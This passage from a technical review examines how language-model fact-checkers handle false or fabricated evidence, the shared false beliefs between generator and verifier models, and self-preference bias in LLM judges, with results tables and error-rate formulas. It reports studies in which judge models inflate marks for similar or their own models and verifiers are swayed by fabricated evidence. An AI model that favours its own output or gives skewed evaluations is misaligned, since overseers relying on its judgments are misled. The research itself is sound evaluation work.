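| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 71.6% | 26.4% | −0.190 | −0.11 |
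| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 40.2% | 24.7% | −0.521 | −0.33 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 30.0% | 30.8% | −0.661 | −0.36 |

Closed-book accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model resists false evidence. Qwen3-32B had much higher closed-book accuracy than DeepSeek-v3, but false evidence lowered its accuracy by more than twice DeepSeek-v3's 19 points. Within the Llama3 family, larger models did better, and the 70-billion-parameter model reached a Margin of 0.50.

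A negative Margin is strange because it means false evidence changed right verdicts more often than true evidence changed wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B changed most of their right verdicts, so of the three models that Sun and colleagues call stubborn, only Mistral-7B fits the description.

Differences in the evidence may partly explain this. A language model wrote the false passages to contradict the originals, while the true ones came from real fact-checks and may support a verdict only indirectly. In *ClashEval*, where the passage stated the answer outright, models rarely kept a wrong answer after reading a correct passage, whereas in PAVE they kept 56% to 75% of their stable wrong verdicts. A builder could test this explanation by having the same model rewrite the true evidence in the style of the false passages without changing its facts.

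### Claims about events after training

PAVE also includes 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's current-events page. The events all happened after the tested models were trained. Sun and colleagues kept only the claims that the models misjudged without evidence, then supplied true evidence.

| Model | CR on stable wrong verdicts, older claims | CR on stable wrong verdicts, new events | Still wrong about new events after reading |
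|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 30.8% | 94.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 90.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 40.8% | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.7% | 54.0% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.4% | 27.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 43.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% |
| Phi-4 | 42.8% | 24.4% | 75.5% |

Llama3-8B had the worst Margin but is the best model here, probably because it readily accepts passages, which hurts when they are false and helps when they are true and new. Gemini-2.5-flash had the second-best Margin but rejected almost three quarters of these true claims despite being given evidence for them.

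Every claim in the test is true, so the test cannot distinguish a model that reads the evidence well from one that tends to answer Supported. Adding false claims about recent events would fix this. The odds printed for some models also need recalculating. GPT-4o-mini's odds for unstable wrong verdicts on older claims are printed as 0.345, but its correction rate of 57.59% gives odds of 1.36.

A closed-book verdict on an event after the model's training should count for very little in the Bayesian rule. Suppose the verifier has never heard of the event and gives a true claim a probability *p* of 0.05. A supporting passage with *r* = 0.9 raises the probability only to 0.32, so the verifier rejects the claim. If the builder's program instead sets *p* to 0.5 for every claim dated after the model's training, the same passage raises the probability to 0.9.

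The program has to compare the claim's date with the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model may not do so. When asked about a football match on 18 May 2025, GPT-4o-mini gave October 2023 as its cutoff but still classified the claim as supported. Undated claims such as "X is the prime minister" are harder because nothing in them shows that the model's knowledge may be out of date.

### Choosing the more stable source

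Sun and colleagues also propose a method for choosing between belief and evidence while the checker runs. They ask for the probability that the claim is true several times with the evidence and several times without it, and measure how much the answers vary. The measure is a Jensen–Shannon divergence:

instability = *H*(average probability) − average of *H*(each probability)

Here *H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *q* is 0.5. If two runs give 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the instability is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. The instability is 0 if both runs give 0.9 and also if both give 0.5, because it measures disagreement between runs, not uncertainty that the runs share.

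The method subtracts the instability with evidence from the instability without it. If the result is at or below a threshold, which was between −0.08 and −0.06 on validation data, the verifier keeps its closed-book verdict. Otherwise it uses the verdict it reached with the evidence. In one case, the evidence was muddled for the claim that pupils arrested at school are less likely to graduate. The instability was 0.001 without evidence and 0.224 with it, so the difference was −0.22 and the method discarded the evidence.

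The next table gives accuracy with five runs of each kind. "Best alternative" is the highest average among the other methods tested, such as asking the model whether the evidence is correct.

| Model | False evidence | True evidence | Average | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.2% | 63.0% | 57.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 59.0% | 65.2% | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.8% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
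| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4% | 67.1% | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| Phi-4 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 51.1% | 65.0% | 58.1% | 62.2% |

The method clearly helped the two smallest models but did worse than an alternative on Phi-4 and Gemini-2.5-flash. With two possible labels, an average of 57% to 63% is not far above guessing. The average also gives true and false evidence equal weight. A verifier that read every passage perfectly and always followed it would score 50% on this average, but where nine passages in ten are right it would score 90%, compared with about 65% for Llama3-8B with this method.

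Stability is also a weak sign of truth, as the unanimous verdicts showed. For GPT-4o-mini, instability without evidence was about the same whether the verdict was right or wrong, while instability with evidence was higher when the verdict was wrong. The method therefore works by detecting the inconsistent verdicts that bad evidence causes, and it should fail when false evidence leads to the same wrong verdict on every run. It also takes ten verifier calls per claim, or six with the three-run version.

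### Verifiers misled by false evidence

Fabricated evidence can make false claims more convincing to a model. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce MisBelief, a set of 4,800 false claims based on news stories, with invented evidence that is hard to disprove. Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The evidence raised the scores by 93% on average.

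GPT-5's score on the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with it. Cruder fabrications lowered the score slightly, to 1.72, so a verifier that resists obvious fakes may still accept careful ones. Reasoning made Qwen-turbo do worse, raising its score from 3.36 to 4.05. The evidence also affected the advice models gave, and GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations after reading it.

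Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having a second model read the evidence first and write a warning about what the evidence seemed intended to make the reader believe. GPT-5's belief in false claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with warnings written by GPT-4.1, 3.37 with its own and 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B's. GPT-4.1 had also produced the evidence, which probably made its warnings unusually good. Honest evidence is also meant to convince its reader, so a builder should check how far the warnings lower belief in true claims.

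Results on health questions are similar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested models with helpful, harmful and deliberately deceptive documents, and varied whether the user's question presupposed the right answer. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a University of Waterloo thesis, extends the work to six models. Helpful documents brought agreement with the medical consensus close to its maximum, while documents written from scratch to deceive could bring it close to zero. Including one helpful document among deceptive ones restored much of the agreement. Models resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 better than falsehoods about other health topics.

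The thesis also tested five models on claims about COVID-19 and on news rumours. The models often reversed their verdicts when the evidence supported the opposite side, and the order of two conflicting documents affected the result. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) likewise reports that models anchor on early evidence and that later reasoning fails to override this. A model that seems to weigh its sources may therefore be responding to their order in the prompt.

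### What it costs to question every passage

Asking a model to question its evidence makes it doubt good evidence too. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a prompt called Context-Driven Decomposition, which has the model work through five steps:

1. Give the answer that the passage implies.
2. Give its own answer.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the statement responsible and check it against established facts.
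5. Decide.

Gemini-2.5-Flash was first given 500 questions, each with a common misconception as the only passage. It answered 15.0% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five-step prompt. On 2,250 altered passages for questions and FEVER claims, its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. A simple instruction to override the passage when it contradicts established facts reached 73.5%, so most of the gain did not require the five steps. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus gained 2 to 5 points.

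On the unaltered versions of the same passages, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. The two prompts therefore do equally well when a share *f* of passages is false, where

84.9(1 − *f*) + 63.0*f* = 67.2(1 − *f*) + 78.1*f*

This gives *f* = 0.54, so the five steps score higher than the ordinary prompt only if more than 54% of the passages are false. If one passage in ten were false, the ordinary prompt would score about 83% and the five steps about 68%.

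Chen and colleagues tried using the longer prompt only when a check found a strong contradiction. This sent 30% of the altered passages through the five steps and reached 68.5%, one point more than expected from choosing 30% at random. They present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a defence for live systems. Gemini-2.5-Flash had also written the altered passages, which may have affected its results.

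### Follow the source or weigh it

Some builders have the verifier always follow its evidence, as Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues did, and treat false passages as a retrieval problem. The strongest reason for this policy is that people can check the result. If a verdict follows its passage, a reader can find the false page, whereas an error in the model's memory has no page to find or correct. Correcting or removing the false page also fixes every verdict that relied on it.

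Following the passage also works better when passages are mostly right. None of the seven models in PAVE had stable beliefs reliable enough to overrule a passage that is right 90% of the time, and the five-step prompt lost far more on good passages than it would gain on a few bad ones.

Better retrieval can also expose false passages. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a system that searches several sources for both the claim and its negation, which makes the verifier less likely to see only a single false page. Pavlíček and colleagues' prompt tells the verifier to return Conflicting when passages contradict each other on the same point and no correction or later date settles it. It also tells the verifier not to count repeated or copied passages as extra support. Neither the search nor the prompt uses the model's own beliefs about the claim.

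Letting the model weigh its sources makes more sense where nobody can fix retrieval. On the open web, the only page about a claim may be false, and someone may have written it to deceive. Pham and Tran cite a search engine that in May 2024 advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Both answers were faithful to the pages retrieved, a forum joke and a satirical article, but almost any model would judge the advice wrong from its own knowledge. A verifier that ignores *p* repeats such pages even when *p* is close to 0 or 1 and well measured.

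A builder can serve both purposes by using one call to get a verdict on the text and a separate closed-book call to get the model's belief. A short program then applies the Bayesian rule, with *p* and *r* measured on labelled claims, and shows the reader the passage's verdict along with any disagreement. A verifier trained to follow its text can still give the first verdict, because it no longer has to decide whether the text is true. If *r* changes, for instance because the search now covers a less reliable site, the builder changes one number instead of retraining a model. Where no one has measured *p*, the program should follow the passage and label the verdict as applying only to the text.

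## When a model checks its own output

Language models now check a lot of text that language models wrote, such as chatbot answers and generated summaries. The checker is often the same model that wrote the text, or one from the same family. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Queen formed in Liverpool and writes this in an answer. If the same model then checks the claim against a page that correctly gives London, it still holds the belief that produced the error. It may therefore trust that belief over the page and return Supported.

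A model's false beliefs are a main source of the false claims in its own text, but they match the false claims in text written by people only some of the time.

### What a shared belief does to the error rate

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let *e* be the share of the generator's claims that are false, where the generator is the model that wrote the text. Let *s* be the share of those false claims that the verifier also believes, and *q* the probability that it overrules a correct passage refuting a claim it believes. The verifier then misses a false claim with probability *sq*, so

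measured error rate = *e*(1 − *sq*)

As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false (*e* = 0.20) and that a verifier overrules the evidence on 40% of the false claims it would judge true without the evidence (*q* = 0.4). A verifier that wrote the text might judge 90% of the false claims true without the evidence (*s* = 0.9). It would overrule the evidence on 72 of those 180 claims and flag the other 128 false claims, giving a measured error rate of 12.8%. An unrelated verifier with *s* = 0.3 would judge 60 of the false claims true without the evidence, overrule the evidence on 24 and flag 176, giving 17.6%. Both rates are below the true 20%.

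The formula assumes that the search always returns a correct passage that settles the claim, that the verifier follows the passage unless it holds the false belief, and that it never rejects a true claim. The formula also uses one value of *q* for every belief, although models hold some beliefs more firmly than others.

Published values of *q* range from about 0.05 in *ClashEval* to between 0.56 and 0.75 in PAVE. The table shows the measured error rate across that range when the true error rate is 20%.

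| Probability of overruling (*q*) | Verifier shares 90% of false beliefs | Verifier shares 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| 0.40 | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| 0.65 | 8.3% | 16.1% |

How closely the generator and the verifier are related hardly matters if the verifier nearly always follows its evidence. If the verifier often overrides the evidence, the relationship can reverse a ranking of generators. With *q* = 0.4, a generator that is wrong 25% of the time gets a measured error rate of 16.0% if its verifier is a close relative. That is lower than the 17.6% measured for a generator that is wrong 20% of the time and has an unrelated verifier.

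An unrelated verifier can make the opposite mistake and reject true claims that it disbelieves. If it disbelieves 80 of the 800 true claims and overrules the supporting evidence for 40% of those, it reports 32 errors that do not exist. Its measured error rate becomes 20.8%, which is close to the true rate even though it has misjudged 56 claims.

### How often two models share a false belief

The best evidence about *s* comes from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% for random choices.

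These rates are too high to use as *s*, because they leave out the questions that the second model got right. Kim and colleagues also report how often two models give the same wrong answer among questions that at least one of them got wrong, which is about 24% on both leaderboards. Call the rate when both are wrong *A* and this lower rate *B*. If the two models make equally many errors, then

*s* = 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*B*)

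For models from different companies with average accuracy, this gives an *s* of about 0.34 on HELM and 0.30 on Hugging Face. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, sharing a company raises *s* to only about 0.37 on HELM, while sharing both company and architecture raises it to about 0.46 on Hugging Face.

These estimates are rough because they combine averages over many pairs of models. Multiple-choice questions also limit every model to the same few wrong answers, so two models are more likely to make the same mistake by chance than in free text. Still, the estimates suggest that the invented 0.3 for an unrelated verifier is realistic.

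The invented 0.9 for a model checking itself may be too high. Some false claims are guesses, and a model that guessed a date may give a different one when asked again. The value should be highest for common misconceptions that the model learned firmly.

Models from different companies make similar mistakes in other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve.

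### Judging without evidence

A judge with no evidence and no reference answer can rely only on its own beliefs, so *q* is in effect 1. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions. In a separate step, the researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model by comparing their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

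Judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, compared with Llama's 51%. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as mistakes wherever the judge was wrong.

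These results describe the worst case and apply directly to methods that check claims without retrieval. With a passage, the verifier can find out that a shared belief is false, so the bias should shrink to the extent that the verifier follows the passage.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

Apart from shared beliefs, a judge might favour a text because it wrote that text, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right.

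Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate a model's bias toward its own answers from real differences in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 open-ended tasks, and the researchers kept pairs with nearly equal scores. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured a model's bias as the rate at which it chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

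Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Versions of the same model can also differ. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of +0.226, while the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of only +0.024.

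The method depends on GPT-5 and Gemini scoring fairly. If they underrate LongCat's answers, some of LongCat's apparent bias is good judgment. *UDA* (2025) also reports that the direction of the bias varies. On one benchmark, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

In these tests, models seem to prefer their own answers mostly because they think those answers read better. Style matters less when a verifier decides whether a page supports a claim, especially if another step has already split the text into short claims, which removes most of the style. A model that prefers its own essays therefore won't necessarily be lenient with its own claims, and an auditor should worry more about beliefs that the writer and verifier share.

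### The model's own text as evidence

A verifier that sees its earlier answer alongside the retrieved passages may treat that answer as another source. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested a similar situation, in which a model wrote a background passage for a question and then answered the question using both that passage and one retrieved from Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions where exactly one of the two passages led the model to the right answer.

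GPT-4 answered more than 91% of the questions correctly when its own passage was right, but only 18% to 19% when the retrieved passage was right. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models scored between 15% and 22% when the retrieved passage was right. GPT-4 had answered all of its questions of this second kind correctly when given only the retrieved passage. Models also preferred passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

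The study attributes the preference mainly to the form of the passages. The generated passages resembled the question more closely and were complete, whereas the retrieved ones were cut to about 100 words. The preference persisted even when the generated passage contradicted the model's own knowledge, so the researchers concluded that a bias towards existing beliefs was not a key factor.

Later results are mixed. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites a 2025 study by a different Chen and colleagues, in which factual accuracy outweighed the preference for generated text. It also tested several methods of shortening or rewriting retrieved documents, some of which used a language model. Methods that kept the answer in the text equally often led to similar accuracy, whether or not they used a language model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025)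 had a model judge the relevance of 4,000 documents in their original and machine-rewritten forms, and found no strong preference for either form.

The preference can also enter earlier, during the search. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that search models trained on relevance labels learn to rank machine-written passages higher. A verifier that searches the open web may then retrieve a page written by a related model that repeats the same error, which adds almost no independent support.

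### Beliefs that steer the search

Some fact-checking systems use a model's knowledge to find evidence. HerO, which came second in a 2024 fact-checking competition, has Llama 3.1 write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim and then searches for real text that resembles them. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) tested whether bias in these articles affects the final verdict by running HerO on 500 AVeriTeC claims, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 replacing the original 70-billion-parameter one. The model both shaped the search and gave the verdict, although the claims it checked were made by people, not by the model itself.

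Bakke and Heggelund prompted the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view. They describe about half of the retrieved evidence as unique to each prompt. Their overlap scores, from 0.42 to 0.56, are the number of documents that two searches shared divided by the number that either returned. If both searches returned equally many documents, 28% to 41% of each search's documents were missing from the other's, which is substantial but less than half.

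The model refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, but refused to write a refuting article for only 2. The paper's abstract describes the refused claims as ones the model believes to be false, while the main text describes them as potentially harmful. The claim that 5G causes COVID-19, which was among them, fits both descriptions. Bakke and Heggelund did not compare the refusals with the model's closed-book verdicts, so safety training alone could explain them. Either way, the search loses articles that would have led it to supporting evidence.

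The final verdicts barely changed. Articles written to support the claims raised the share of Supported verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share of Refuted verdicts from 66.8% to 62.8%. The other two prompts changed no label's share by more than 0.8 percentage points.

The paper's other experiment makes it unlikely that the verdicts were stable because the verifier ignored its evidence. Without any evidence, the model answered NEI for 47% of the claims, compared with 2.4% in the full system. The published agreement rates imply that it labelled 99 claims Supported from memory and that the full system gave 38 of these the same label, when about 28 would have matched by chance. It labelled 133 claims Refuted from memory, and the full system agreed on 108 of them, when about 89 would have matched by chance. The model's answers from memory were therefore only weakly related to the final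 verdicts, and some of the extra matches must be claims that both got right.

This reduces the worry about biased searches, at least for a small model on claims made by people. Some worry remains because individual verdicts can change in both directions while the overall share of each label stays the same. For the one claim that Bakke and Heggelund trace in detail, the four versions of the system returned three different labels.

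### Choosing a verifier from another family

Replacing a related verifier with one from a different family lowers *s* by less than a builder might hope, from 0.46 to 0.30 by the Hugging Face estimates. With *e* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.4, that change raises the measured error rate only from 16.4% to 17.6%. Halving *q* while keeping the related verifier would raise it further, to 18.2%.

Company names are also a poor guide to how independent two models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, counting two as similar if their answers to open-ended prompts compressed well together, after a correction for how often each character appears. They then measured shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.167 for the most similar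 pairs and 0.086 for the most different. When they instead grouped pairs by similarity of meaning, the averages were nearly equal (0.141 and 0.139).

A builder can estimate *s* and *q* for each candidate verifier on a sample of the generator's claims that people have found to be false. The share that the verifier calls true without seeing evidence estimates *s*. The share of those that it still calls true after reading a refuting passage estimates *q*, though misreading will inflate this estimate. The best verifier is the one with the lowest *sq* among those that don't reject too many true claims.

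Asking several models to vote is less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not show which one.

Another option is a small classifier trained to decide whether a document supports a statement. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for this approach partly because large models used as judges risk favouring their own output. A small classifier probably contains less knowledge about the world. However, it can learn to predict labels from the wording of claims, as the classifiers trained on FEVER did, so it also needs to be tested on claims without the documents.

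### Starting a fresh conversation

A model that checks its text in the same conversation where it wrote it is more likely to keep its answer, because it has already committed to the claims. A fresh conversation removes that commitment and keeps the old answer from competing with the passages. The model's beliefs stay the same, so a fresh conversation can lower *q* but not *s*.

The indirect evidence is encouraging. The eight models in Jeripity Venkata's study of written reasoning followed a false document 95% to 99% of the time when they received it in a single message and were told to use nothing else. If verifiers followed a correct passage as readily, *q* would be close to zero. But real passages leave more room for a model's belief to affect how it reads them, and the fresh prompt must also include the claim, which still states that belief.

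Hiding who wrote the text is a reasonable precaution, though it may not be enough. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's biases judgments in both directions. *UDA* describes earlier work in which large models favoured their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when the judge saw real names, while small models did the reverse.

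### Requiring a quotation

A builder can also require the verifier to quote a sentence from the evidence with every verdict of Supported or Refuted. A program checks that the sentence appears in the evidence and changes the verdict to NEI if it does not. This should make it harder for the model to overrule the evidence. In the Queen example, a page that gives London has no sentence saying the band formed in Liverpool, so the verifier has nothing suitable to quote for a verdict of Supported.

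A model asked to quote its evidence can still quote an irrelevant sentence, as a Llama model did in Deng and colleagues' deletion test, or quote the right sentence and give a verdict that contradicts it, as Xu's judges did. A stronger version gives another model only the claim and the quotation and asks whether the quotation supports the claim. The builder would need to compare results with and without this step, because a single sentence may leave out context that the verdict depends on.

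*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) is the closest test of letting sources decide, though its task is different. Its system reads a stream of claims and decides which ones a language model should learn. When a model was the only judge, 21 to 23 of every 1,000 claims learned were false. The full system also checks claims against prior knowledge and lets claims with a source bypass the judge. With these changes, 5 to 9 per 1,000 were false. The full system also learned more than twice as many genuine updates to old facts, which the judge tended to reject. All the remaining false claims had entered through the judge, not the sources. Real sources are sometimes wrong, so a live system would probably do worse.

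### What this means for published factuality scores

Many published scores for the accuracy of generated text come from pipelines like the ones in this section. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into small factual claims and reports the share that a reliable source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) also checks each claim against retrieved evidence. Both use evidence to avoid depending on a model's memory, but a language model still judges whether the evidence supports each claim.

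A score from such a pipeline is easiest to trust when the verifier is equally unrelated to every generator. With the invented figures, a generator that is right 80% of the time scores 87.2% with a verifier that shares its beliefs and 82.4% with an unrelated one. A table that ranks several generators with one verifier therefore favours generators related to that verifier, by an amount that depends on *q*.

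The same problem can affect the labels used to train and test other checkers. For one of their nine datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write long answers about obscure subjects, split the answers into claims, and had Llama-3.1-70B check each claim with a method similar to FActScore. If both models share a false belief and it overrides the evidence when the larger model checks the claim, the dataset labels a false claim as true, and a detector that correctly doubts the claim is scored as wrong. Using obscure subjects probably reduces this risk, because false claims about them are more often guesses than firm beliefs.

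Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating scores separately for each pair of judge and model, using answers with known labels. For a factuality score, people can label a sample of the generator's claims and count how many of the false ones the verifier rejected. Dividing the measured error rate by the share of false claims rejected gives an estimate of the true rate. If the verifier rejected 64 of 100 false claims and measured an error rate of 12.8%, the corrected rate is 12.8/0.64, or 20%. With only 100 false claims, the estimate has a range of roughly 17% to 23%. The correction also assumes that the verifier rejects no true claims, and labeling some of the claims it rejected would test that assumption.
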